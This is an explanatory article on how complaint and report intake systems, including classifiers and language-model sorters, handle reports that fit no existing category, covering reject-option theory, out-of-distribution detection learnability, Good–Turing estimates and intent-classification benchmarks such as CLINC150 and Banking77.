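# How AI Intake Systems Handle Reports That Fit No Existing Category

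## What an intake system does, and how a report can fail to fit

An intake system is the combination of form, classifier and rules that receives a report and routes it to a queue, office or software tool. Regulators use them for consumer complaints, social media platforms for posts that users flag as harmful, and city governments for requests about potholes and missed rubbish collections. Most sort reports into a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories that often has several levels. An out-of-schema report fits no category in the taxonomy, but the system still has to handle it.

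For a long time people did nearly all of the sorting. Either the reporter picked a category from a menu or a clerk read the text and chose one. Trained classifiers and language models now do a growing share, partly because there are more reports to sort. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6,635,400 in 2025, or about 18,000 a day, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The report links the surge to language models and software agents that let people file duplicate and spurious complaints in bulk. Consumers still choose the category themselves at the CFPB, so its process shows what a category does even without an AI sorter.

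### From the form to the handler

A tenant whom a debt collector is pursuing for rent she does not owe can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). She selects a product (debt collection), a sub-product, an issue and usually a sub-issue, describes what happened in her own words and names the company. According to the CFPB's *Company Response Manual*, Consumer Response staff then check that the complaint is complete, concerns a consumer financial product and does not belong with another regulator. If it passes, they route it to the company. In 2025, 97% of the complaints that went to companies were sent within a day. The company has 15 calendar days to answer, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first.

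So the company she named, more than the category, determines who answers her. The category still affects whether a complaint is one for the Bureau to handle. In 2025 the Bureau sent companies 92% of credit-reporting complaints but only 51% of complaints about deposit advances (short-term loans against future income), and it referred another 36% of the deposit-advance complaints to other regulators. The category also changes the form. A consumer who starts with a checking account and selects "Problem with credit report or credit score" goes to the credit-reporting branch, which has a different list of issues.

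The category also determines how the complaint appears in the public database, where the Bureau keeps each consumer's original selections from the options on the form that day. The CFPB's *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023) records that "Rental debt" became an option only on 24 August 2023. A tenant who complained about rental debt the month before had to choose something like "Other debt" or "I do not know", so filtering the database by rental debt today will not find her complaint.

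The company also assigns its reply to a category. It can close the complaint with monetary relief, with other relief or with an explanation, or it can send the complaint back. Complaints sent back as "Incorrect company" or "Sent to regulator" go through the Bureau's review again, which delays the consumer. Those sent back as duplicates are removed from both the totals and the public database. The CFPB found that when the closure category did not match the written reply, companies had most often marked "Closed with explanation" although the consumer had received relief. In June 2026 the Bureau issued a new manual to standardise these categories because credit reporting agencies had not used them uniformly, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address 'flaws' in consumer complaint system* (2026).

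Elsewhere, reports are mostly just counted. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not respond to each complaint. It uses complaints to target investigations and spot fraud trends, a spokesperson explained in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. A complaint filed under the wrong heading therefore counts as evidence for the wrong trend.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many reports fit badly. Consumers chose a product in all but about 800 of the CFPB's 6.6 million complaints, but that is weak evidence of good fit because the form has residual categories (catch-alls such as "Other problem") at several levels.

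### Five ways of not fitting

Reports fail to fit for different reasons, and a better taxonomy cures only one of them outright.

That case involved a known harm that was missing from the list. Landlords and collectors chased tenants for rent long before 2023, but the form had no entry for it. Once the Bureau added one, these reports fit.

A new kind of harm is harder to classify because whoever wrote the list of categories had never encountered it. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) includes a parent's complaint to the FTC about a chatbot's remarks after a son's funeral. It opens "This may not be the right place for this but", and the parent seems to have had this problem. Somebody has to read such reports before a category for them can exist, so a better taxonomy helps only later reporters.

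Some reports fit several categories. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains codes that manufacturers and hospitals use to describe device failures. People, rather than AI, choose the codes. The forum's draft coding guide, IMDRF (2024), gives the example of a device that signalled a low battery and shut down although someone had charged it that morning. This report needs two codes, one for premature battery discharge and one for unexpected shutdown. A form that accepts only one code would record only one of these problems, so it helps to let people choose more than one, however long the list is.

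A report can be clear and still fall outside the remit of the body that receives it. Under the CFPB's *Consumer complaint program*, the Bureau refers complaints about banks it does not supervise to the federal regulator responsible for those banks. Referrals of all kinds made up 3% of complaints in 2025. A category for reports that belong elsewhere can speed the transfer, but adding one does not give the body the power to handle them itself.

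The last case is a report with too little information. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines* (2026), which govern the American version of the international classification of diseases, distinguish this case from a missing category. A coder uses an "other" code when the record contains detail for which no specific code exists, and an "unspecified" code when the record has too little detail to support a more specific one. New categories can help only with the "other" cases. Where a disease category has no "unspecified" code, the "other" code may stand for both, and a statistician who later counts those cases cannot separate them.

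### What a system can do with such a report

The simplest response is a forced fit, in which the out-of-schema report goes into an existing category as if it belonged there. Software can make this unavoidable. dottxt, a company whose tools constrain the output of language models, warns that a model that must return one of a fixed set of values will pick the closest one, resulting in "silent misclassification". Nothing in the record marks the choice as doubtful.

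Using a residual category is more honest, but people do it too often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its "Other" code for device reports because it had added "noise" to the data. Anyone who used the replacement, "No Code Available", was expected to propose a new code as well.

Abstention means the system declines to choose a category. A residual category has its own queue and line in the statistics, whereas abstention leaves the question open, so its value depends on what happens next. The system can ask the reporter a question, which suits a report with too little information. The IMDRF guide gives the example of a ventilator first reported only as "inoperative". The manufacturer should code what it knows, plus "Insufficient Information", and replace the latter with "Failure to Power Up" once follow-up shows that the machine was booting endlessly. The system can also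 escalate the report to a person or a more capable system for a decision. Escalation helps only if the person can do something besides pick from the same list.

Finally, someone can propose a new category. dottxt recommends that a model that answers "other" also write a short description, and that the operator later add the frequent descriptions to the list. Regulators do this more slowly. The CFPB's 2023 revision drew on five years of feedback and replaced a list from 2017. According to the change-request form for IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology*, requests close on 1 September each year and the revised terminology appears in March. A request that arrives on 2 September therefore waits about a year and a half. In the 2025 cycle, IMDRF (2026) accepted 128 of 380 change requests.

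### Three kinds of machine sorter

A trained classifier learns from past reports that already have a category. It scores a new report against each category it has seen and picks the one with the highest score. In the usual design the scores add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A language model can sort reports without this training, because the operator lists the categories in its prompt. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), for example, list the possible intents (what a speaker may want), define a label for anything out of scope and specify the output format. Nearest-neighbour matching turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. It then gives a new report the category of the nearest stored reports, or of the nearest category average. Operators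 can combine these methods. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews research in which a language model sorted complaints better when its prompt included relevant past examples.

None of the three rejects a report unless the designer provides for it. Research on open-set recognition, which is classification where inputs may belong to classes absent from the training data, covers how to add this option. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the standard method for matching. The sorter measures the similarity between the report and the closest category centre. If the similarity reaches a preset threshold, the sorter assigns that category; otherwise, it rejects the report as unknown.

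This measures how familiar the text looks, which is not quite the same as how familiar the problem is. Slang or noisy phrasing can push an ordinary request far from its category's centre, while a request that fits no category can fall just inside the boundary of one. A new kind of fraud described in everyday banking vocabulary may well be classified as an old one.

### The two errors, and why accuracy hides them

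Erlygin and Zaytsev call forced fit "false acceptance." The opposite error is false rejection, in which the system treats a report that fits a category as if it fit none. A system can also choose the wrong category when a right one exists, and an ordinary accuracy test detects only this third error.

Suppose an invented complaints desk receives 1,000 financial complaints a day, of which 980 fit a category and 20 fit none. Its sorter finds the right category for 95% of the complaints that fit. The desk can either force the sorter to choose a category every time or let it abstain below a confidence threshold and have a person read the complaint. The outcomes below are also invented.

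| Reports per day | Sorter always chooses | Sorter may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Fits, right category | 931 | 911 |
| Fits, wrong category | 49 | 24 |
| Fits, but held back (false rejection) | 0 | 45 |
| Fits nothing, placed anyway (forced fit) | 20 | 5 |
| Fits nothing, held back | 0 | 15 |

The usual way to test a sorter is to run it on past reports with known categories and count how often it agrees. Every report in the test belongs to a listed category, so a forced fit cannot occur. If the sorter must also choose a category every time, a false rejection cannot occur either. Both versions of the desk's sorter would score 95% on such a test, and they would score the same if 200 complaints a day fitted no category. Including the out-of-schema reports in the total barely helps, because a sorter that never abstains and places the other 980 correctly is 98% accurate despite getting all 20 wrong.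 An operator who counts only the reports that the sorter placed gets a higher figure for the abstaining version, 911 of 935 or about 97%, because that count leaves out the 45 people whose ordinary complaints are waiting for a human reader.

The remedy is to measure known and unknown inputs separately. Erlygin and Zaytsev give the two standard rates. The first is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, which at the desk is 100% when the sorter always chooses a category and 25% when it may abstain. The second is the share of known inputs that the system either rejects or puts in the wrong category, which is 5% when the sorter always chooses and 7% when it may abstain. The second rate combines two errors with different consequences, since a falsely rejected report at least reaches a person, while a miscategorized one may not. Where the threshold should lie depends on how much harm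 each error does.

*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) reports that further training on known categories improved the language model Llama 3's classification, but its ability to detect unlisted requests stayed limited compared with specialised methods, because the training had included no examples of them. A real desk may have a worse problem. If clerks have put 20 misfits a day into existing categories for years, the labelled examples include those errors, and the test will mark a sorter as correct each time it makes the same mistake.

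## Theory: when to refuse a category, and what cannot be known

The invented complaints desk needs a confidence threshold below which its sorter leaves a report unclassified. C. K. Chow published a formula for setting one in 1970, in a paper on the trade-off between errors and refusals in pattern recognition. The formula works when a report could fit more than one category on the sorter's list, but not when it fits none of them. Researchers have since proved that no method can detect reports that fit no category in every setting.

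### What a refusal costs

Suppose that misrouting a report is a loss of 10 units to the desk and having a person read it is a loss of 1. Suppose also that the person always routes reports correctly and that the sorter's probabilities are accurate. If the most probable category has probability p, filing the report there is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from filing is 10 × (1 − p). The loss from reading is always 1, so the two are equal at p = 0.9. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from filing is 0.5, so the desk should file the report. At p = 0.8, it is 2, so a person should read the report.

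Chow's rule is to refuse when the highest probability is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a refusal to the cost of an error. If a refusal costs 1, the threshold is 0.99 when an error costs 100 and 0.5 when it costs 2. At the original costs of 1 per refusal and 10 per error, the sorter that always chooses costs the desk 690 units a day, because it makes 69 errors (49 wrong categories and 20 forced fits). The version that may abstain costs 350, because it makes 29 errors and sends 60 reports to a reader.

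The sorter's probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold for refusal. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a refusal costs 0.2 and an error costs 1, so the threshold is 0.8 and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But suppose an error costs 10 and having a person read the report costs 1. If a sorter shows 0.95 for credit card complaints and is right on only 85% of them, the desk files them at an average cost of 1.5, which is more than the cost of having them read. Separate thresholds for each category can correct for this if the operator knows where the sorter is overconfident, but they can't catch individual errors that look just like correct answers. In tests of small language models on short factual questions, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its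 Own Hallucinations for Free?*, found that 36% of items drew wrong answers with too much confidence for a threshold to catch.

Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose a complaint is 97% likely to concern a late fee and 3% likely to concern a threat of violence. If filing a threat under late fees counts as a loss of 100 and reading the complaint counts as a loss of 1, then filing it as a late fee has an expected loss of 3, three times the loss from reading it, even though the top probability is well above 0.9.

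Many operators would struggle to assign a numerical penalty to a refusal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that Pietraszek proposed in 2005, in which the operator sets the highest tolerable error rate among filed reports and the sorter files as many as possible within that limit. The operator can also fix the share of reports that the sorter must file and minimise the errors among them, which probably suits an office with a fixed number of readers.

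### When the reader can be wrong too

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every refusal. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that this amounts to assuming a reviewer with the same loss on every case. The paper instead proposes learning to defer, which means training the model to account for the actual reviewer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model refers these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If a reviewer is biased against some group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to the reviewer.

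The desk can also account for the reader's mistakes. If the reader routes a given report correctly with probability q, the expected cost of reading it is 1 + 10 × (1 − q), and the sorter should hand it over when p is below q − 0.1. The threshold is the original 0.9 for a perfect reader and 0.75 for one who is right 85% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that without a reading fee, the best rule is to defer whenever the top category's probability is no higher than the expert's chance of being right. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes the fee by writing the cost of deferring as a weight on the expert's errors plus a fixed amount. At the desk, the weight is 10 and the fixed amount is 1.

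For an out-of-schema report, this formula awkwardly favors not sending it to a reader who must pick from the same list. That reader cannot be right, so q is 0. Misfiling the report directly gives a loss of 10, while having someone read it and then misfile it gives a loss of 11.

The formula extends to several reviewers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews work in which each expert has a separate cost for each input. Suppose a clerk costs 1 and is right on 60% of a difficult kind of report, a specialist costs 3 and is right on 99%, and each error costs 10. Counting errors, the clerk costs 5 per report on average and the specialist 3.1, so these reports should go straight to the specialist.

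Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their constructed example, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the data handles neither group well. If it learns together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

All of these methods need an estimate of q, which comes from the reader's past decisions on similar reports. No such decisions exist for a kind of report that nobody has seen.

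### Why a fixed list hides new kinds

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes refusal for ambiguity from refusal for novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as refusal where the correct label is uncertain, and novelty rejection as refusal where there was little or no training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity, but its derivation assumes that the right category is on the list.

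Most trained classifiers build in the same assumption through a function called softmax. The classifier gives each category a raw score, which can be any number. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The table shows an invented classifier with three categories of debt.

| Complaint | Raw scores (credit card, medical, mortgage) | Softmax probabilities |
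|---|---|---|
| Hospital bill paid by credit card | 2.0, 1.8, −1.0 | 53.5%, 43.8%, 2.7% |
| Ordinary credit card debt | 6.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
| Rent that the tenant does not owe | −4.0, −9.0, −10.0 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |

The rent complaint scores low in every category, but its score for credit card debt is higher than the others by the same margins as in the ordinary case. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the two complaints get identical probabilities. With a threshold of 0.9, the sorter files the rent complaint under credit cards, while a person reads the hospital bill, which does fit one of the categories.

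The raw scores separate the two complaints here, and a detector could use them. But ordinary training gives no reason to trust their overall level, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training error, unchanged.

Chow's reasoning still works if the desk also accounts for u, the chance that a report fits nothing on the list. If p is the sorter's probability for the best category, assuming the report fits one of them, then the chance that this category is right is (1 − u) × p. With p = 0.99 and u = 0.2, that is about 0.79, and a person should read the report. However, the desk has no source for u, since the sorter provides only p.

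A high p can even be evidence that a report is of a new kind. Suppose a report's true chance of belonging to the best listed category is 0.6. If softmax gives that category 0.6, the other listed categories account for the remaining 0.4 and u is 0. If softmax gives it 1.0, no other listed category is plausible, so u must be 0.4. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves more generally that, in the open-set setting, the best rule can be to refuse when the top softmax probability is *higher* than a threshold that varies by input.

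Adding an "other" class to the training data is also only a partial solution, because the classifier learns what past miscellaneous reports looked like, and a new kind of report may not resemble them. *Learning and the Unknown* makes this argument against background classes and against rejecting uncertain inputs, since "unknowns need not appear to be uncertain to a learning system".

### Distance from known examples

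Another approach is to limit how far a category can extend beyond its examples. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, draws a flat boundary between them and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it is from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side is also labeled "dog".

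Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space, and argue that the classifier has no good basis for any label there. They define open space risk as the share of a category's territory that lies in open space. If "dog" covers 50 units of area and only 10 of them are near real dogs, the risk is 0.8. Cutting the territory to 12 units around the same dogs lowers the risk to about 0.17. Cutting further would cause false rejection, excluding ordinary dogs that differ slightly from those in the training set. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising open space risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their classifier adds a second plane on the far side of the dogs, so the category no longer fills half of all space.

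Bendale (2016) applied the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and proved that it keeps open space risk bounded. This limits how much of the space far from any training example can be assigned to known categories. It does not help when a new kind of report closely resembles those in an existing category.

### When detection is possible at all

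Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could learn to detect unseen classes from examples of known classes alone. "Learnable" here means that as the number of known examples grows, the method's error approaches the lowest error possible in every situation the assumptions allow, including every kind of unseen class. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), finds that no method can do this without assumptions.

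The obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either a known class or an unseen one. "A company keeps calling about money I don't owe" could be an ordinary debt collection complaint or the first report of a new scam. Accepting every such text as an ordinary complaint misses the scam, and flagging every one raises false alarms on ordinary complaints, so no single rule handles both perfectly. The best compromise depends on how common the scam is, which cannot be learned from a training set that contains no examples of it.

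Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unseen inputs never overlap. However many examples the method collects, some texts between and beyond them could be of either kind. Fang and colleagues also found that, for ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A form made up entirely of drop-down menus meets this condition. Free text with a length limit technically does too, but it allows so many possible texts that this gives an office little practical help.

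Their positive results need stronger assumptions. If the known data can follow only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly the best for both the known data and every kind of unseen data that might appear alongside them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the number of examples a method needs depend on the situation, while the stricter definition requires a number that can be fixed in advance. Even so, they proved that a lack of overlap between known and unseen inputs is not enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by at least some known distance. A simple method then accepts any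 input within that distance of a known example and flags the rest. It never accepts an unseen kind, and its false rejections decline as examples fill in the known region. If the known region also has a limited size, the operator can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also learnable without a gap if there is no overlap and the probability density of either the known or the unseen inputs varies smoothly.

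This is close to the nearest-neighbour matching that some intake systems use, so the theory gives those systems a condition to check, namely whether the function that turns text into vectors leaves a gap between old and new kinds of complaint. It probably does when a bank regulator receives a complaint about a malfunctioning ventilator, but there may be no gap for a new variety of card fraud.

Operators can also use their incoming mail, which these theorems leave out. *SCOD* (2024) notes that many existing detectors cannot be learners in this formal sense, because they use only known examples and make no explicit assumptions about distributions. Its own method also learns from an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs, which an operator already has in yesterday's unsorted complaints. It further shows that the best rule for refusing a category is linear in doubt and novelty. With the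 desk's figures, the reasoning above implies that a person should read the report when 10 × (1 − p) + 9 × u/(1 − u) is more than 1. A report with p = 0.99 therefore goes to a reader once u passes about 9%.

### How often a new kind arrives

No method can identify every new kind of problem, but a desk can estimate how common new kinds are. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of reports. If clerks read 1,000 reports, describe the kind of problem in each, and find 30 kinds that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next report is of a kind never seen is 30/1,000, or 3%.

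The reason is that a report removed at random from the pile can be treated as the next arrival. It is new to the other 999 if it was the only one of its kind, and the chance of drawing such a report is 30 in 1,000. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more cautious estimate, adding one to both numbers to get 31/1,001, or about 3.1%. The same reasoning estimates how often rare kinds will recur. If 12 kinds occur exactly twice, the kinds seen once will together account for about 2 × 12/1,000, or 2.4%, of future reports, less than their 3% share of the pile.

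The estimate depends on the clerks recording each kind of report separately. If they put all 30 unusual reports under "Other problem", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate drops to zero. Clerks who draw finer distinctions will get a higher estimate from the same reports. The estimate also differs from the count of 20 misfits a day, because a type of complaint that arrives every week and has no category counts as a misfit each time but as a new kind only the first time.

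Good–Turing also assumes that the reports are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival is as probable as any other. A new law, product or scam breaks this assumption. Suppose last month's pile of 1,000 reports gave an estimate of 3%, and a scam that starts on Monday produces 100 complaints that day. The estimate could not have reflected the scam, and adding the complaints to the pile lowers it to 2.7% during the outbreak, because they increase the total to 1,100 without adding to the kinds seen once. Bulk duplicates, such as those the CFPB attributes to language models and software agents, distort the estimate in the same way. Adding 1,000 copies of common complaints to the original pile would halve the estimate, even though just as many new problems were arriving.

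### Prediction sets with a place for the unseen

Conformal prediction can be added to any classifier and returns a set of possible labels instead of one. It measures how badly each label fits the new input and drops any label that fits worse than the true label did in about 90% of past examples. The set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, averaged over all inputs, if the data are exchangeable.

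Xie and colleagues show that the usual methods also assume that every label has already appeared. Suppose there are 100 past observations and the next label has a 50% chance of being new. A prediction set that can hold only old labels will then be right at most half the time, even though its nominal rate is 90%. Xie and colleagues let the set include a "joker" that stands for all unseen labels, and they prove that the guarantee then holds however many labels exist. Their method divides the permitted 10% of misses between cases where the set omits the correct known label and cases where the label is new but the set has no joker.

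This is sound, but it does not guarantee that the desk will find new kinds of report. With 30 kinds seen once in 1,000 reports, an operator could assign 3.1 of the 10 percentage points of permitted error to missing new labels. The method would then never show a joker, so it would miss every new kind of report and still be right 90% of the time overall. Xie and colleagues present the disappearance of the joker when new labels become rare as an advantage, because protection then has no downside, but it is the wrong result for an office that wants to find rare new problems.

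If the operator assigns only 1 point to missing new labels, at most 1% of all reports will be new and lack a joker, but that could still be a third of the new ones. Another drawback is that the method, when it uses only the counts, attaches the joker at random to about two-thirds of all reports. It can instead compare each report's text with the 30 reports that were alone in their kind, and omit the joker when the report looks more ordinary than at least 21 of them. How much this helps depends, as detection does, on whether new kinds of report look unusual.

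### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misfits are rare. Suppose the desk adds a detector that catches 80% of out-of-schema reports and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Each day it catches 16 of the 20 misfits and flags 98 of the other 980 reports, so only 14% of its 114 flags are real. At five minutes each, the flags take readers nine and a half hours, more than eight of them spent on ordinary reports. Whether readers would stay attentive through about six false alarms for every real one is an empirical question.

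The share is low because the base rate, the proportion of misfits among all reports, is low. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were misfits, the same detector would raise 240 flags and 160 would be real. At the desk's actual base rate of 2%, a detector that catches 80% of misfits can wrongly flag at most about 1.6% of ordinary reports if half its flags are to be real. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random known input as more familiar than a random unknown one. As Fang and colleagues point out, AUC does not depend on how common unknown inputs are. It is useful for comparing detectors, but operators can't use it to work out how many readers they need.

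Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error, missed misfits or false alarms, but increases the other. The table adds two invented settings, one stricter and one looser. Its figures rest on the assumptions that each reading counts as a loss of 1 and always resolves the report.

| Setting | Misfits caught (of 20) | Ordinary reports flagged (of 980) | Flags that are real | Daily cost if a missed misfit costs 10 | Daily cost if it costs 100 |
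|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | none | 200 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 12 | 49 | 20% | 141 | 861 |
| Middle | 16 | 98 | 14% | 154 | 514 |
| Loose | 19 | 294 | 6% | 323 | 413 |

If missing a misfit is as bad as 10 readings, the strict setting is best and the loose one is worse than having no detector. If it is as bad as 100 readings, the loose setting is best, even though 94% of its flags are false. A low share of real flags is therefore not in itself a reason to tighten the threshold. The middle setting is better than no detector whenever missing a misfit is worse than about 7 readings, because it catches 16 misfits in 114 readings.

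Higher volume makes staffing harder. If an office received 18,000 reports a day, as the CFPB did in 2025, the same invented rates would produce 2,052 flags. At five minutes each, reading them would take 171 hours a day, or more than 21 full-time readers. An office with five readers would have to tighten the threshold or leave flags unread, however much harm a missed report might do.

The flags also don't show how many misfits the detector missed. At the middle setting, 4 of the 886 unflagged reports are misfits, about 1 in 220, so the desk would have to read about 2,200 randomly chosen unflagged reports to find ten. The effort is easier to justify if the readers describe each report in their own words, because those descriptions also supply the counts for a Good–Turing estimate.

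## Experiments on intent classifiers and request routers

Software can detect a new kind of report only if it looks different enough from the old kinds. Researchers have measured how different such reports look mostly by using customer-service requests, which a classifier sorts by intent, such as checking a balance or replacing a card. An out-of-scope request matches none of the system's intents.

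### The standard test

Researchers train a classifier on examples of each known intent, then test it on new requests, some of which fit none of those intents. They measure in-scope accuracy, the share of requests with a known intent that the classifier labels correctly, and out-of-scope recall, the share of the other requests that it rejects.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019) introduced a dataset for testing how classifiers handle requests that fit none of their intents. Existing datasets couldn't be used for this because every example in them had a label. The new dataset, now called CLINC150, has 23,700 short requests. Of these, 22,500 are spread evenly over 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. The other 1,200, such as "How are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom,"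 fit none of the intents.

Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect. Some were mistakes by crowd workers who had tried to write a request for a particular intent. Workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics that the researchers found on sites like Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written this way were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

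Larson and colleagues tried three designs. One adds a 151st category and trains it on 100 misfits, one rejects requests below a confidence threshold, and one first runs a separate yes-or-no classifier. BERT, an early language model that developers can train further to sort text, was the most accurate on ordinary requests. With the extra category, it put 96.9% of them under the right intent but caught only 40.3% of the misfits. It caught 52.3% with the threshold, and 59.2% when the extra category was trained on 250 misfits instead of 100. The chatbot platform Rasa caught the most misfits in the study, 66%, and placed the rest under some intent. The thresholds were also sensitive to the amount of training data. Rasa's caught 31% of misfits with 100 training examples per intent and 1% with 50.

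Larson and colleagues worried more about a chatbot assigning a category to a request that fits none than about it rejecting a request that does fit one, because after a wrong rejection the chatbot only asks the user to try again. A wrong rejection does more harm at a complaints desk, where the complaint has to wait for someone to read it.

*Agentic Clustering* (2026), which tests methods for grouping texts, found that two earlier studies of the same problem had dropped the CLINC150 queries that fit none of the dataset's categories. It restored them as a "none" class.

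In a common variant of the test, researchers train the classifier on some of a dataset's intents and treat the rest as out of scope. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024), for example, trains on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and repeats each experiment five times. The method works on datasets that contain no misfits, such as Banking77, which has 13,083 queries from bank customers sorted into 77 intents.

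### Three ways to spot a misfit

The simplest method is a confidence threshold like the one at the complaints desk. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, use a separate set of requests to choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. This requires out-of-scope requests for choosing the threshold, but not for training the model.

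Distance methods ignore the probabilities and measure how far the request's vector lies from those of known examples. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much the examples vary, by dividing each difference by the variation in that dimension. If requests for a new card differ widely along one dimension and hardly at all along another, a request that lies far from the others along the first is probably still ordinary, but one equally far along the second is suspicious.

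A boundary method sets a separate distance limit for each intent, so that an intent customers phrase in many ways gets a wider limit than one they always phrase alike. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use a small language model with 22 million parameters to turn each training request into a vector of 384 numbers. A clustering algorithm then splits each intent's examples into two groups and finds the centre of each, because people who want the same thing may phrase it in different ways. The radius of each group is the average distance of its examples from the centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The system accepts a new request if it lies within the radius of at least one group.

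Suppose the examples in a group lie 10 units from their centre on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the multiple is 0.5. The radius is then 11. For a request 9 units from the centre, the ratio of its distance to the radius is 0.82, so it passes. For a request 14 units away, the ratio is 1.27, and the system rejects it unless another group's boundary contains it.

Only accepted requests go on to the models that choose an intent. On CLINC150 with 75% of the intents known, the full system scored 87.1 for detecting misfits, compared with 66.5 for a version in which the model that chooses the domain also rejected requests. A version that used a larger model, with 135 million parameters, at every stage scored 71.8.

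### Where the scores stand

Those scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision and are high only when both are high. Precision is the share of rejected requests that really were out of scope. The table gives the results Xu and colleagues report on Banking77. The first row is calculated for a program that rejects every request, assuming each intent has the same number of test requests.

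| Method | Misfit F1, 25% of intents known | Misfit F1, 50% known | Misfit F1, 75% known | F1 for known intents, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything (calculated) | 86 | 67 | 40 | 0 |
| Confidence threshold | 39.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 85.0 |
| One learned boundary per intent | 85.1 | 79.4 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Two boundaries per intent (Xu and colleagues) | 94.0 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 70.3 |

Learned boundaries work far better than a plain confidence threshold. On CLINC150, the two-boundary method scores 95.0 when a quarter of the intents are known, 92.0 at half and 87.1 at three quarters, while the threshold scores between 59 and 64. These scores are not comparable with the 66% recall from 2019 because both the measure and the mix of inputs that fit no intent are different.

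Xu and colleagues attribute the decline from left to right to crowding, since more known intents leave less room between them for misfits. Part of the decline also comes from the shrinking share of misfits in the test set. When the classifier knows a quarter of the intents, about three quarters of the test requests are misfits, so a program that rejects everything (top row) already scores 86. The single-boundary method scores slightly lower, at 85.1, but its F1 on known intents is 70.9 against zero, so the misfit score means little without the score for known intents.

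The two-boundary method detects the most misfits but sorts ordinary requests worse. With 75% of the intents known, its F1 for known intents is 16 points lower than the single-boundary method's on Banking77 and 23 points lower on CLINC150. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small models that choose among the intents, which they say another classifier could replace. The boundaries probably contribute too. On CLINC150, Xu and colleagues set the radius only half a standard deviation above the average distance. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of a group's own training examples lie outside its boundary, and any that no other boundary contains would be wrongly rejected.

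They also used some out-of-scope examples to choose that multiple, which an office cannot do for a problem that nobody has reported yet.

### Near misses are harder than strangers

Most of the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 have little to do with any particular business. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards. Rejecting a question about sports results is an easy test for a banking chatbot, whose customers are much more likely to ask for a banking service it does not offer.

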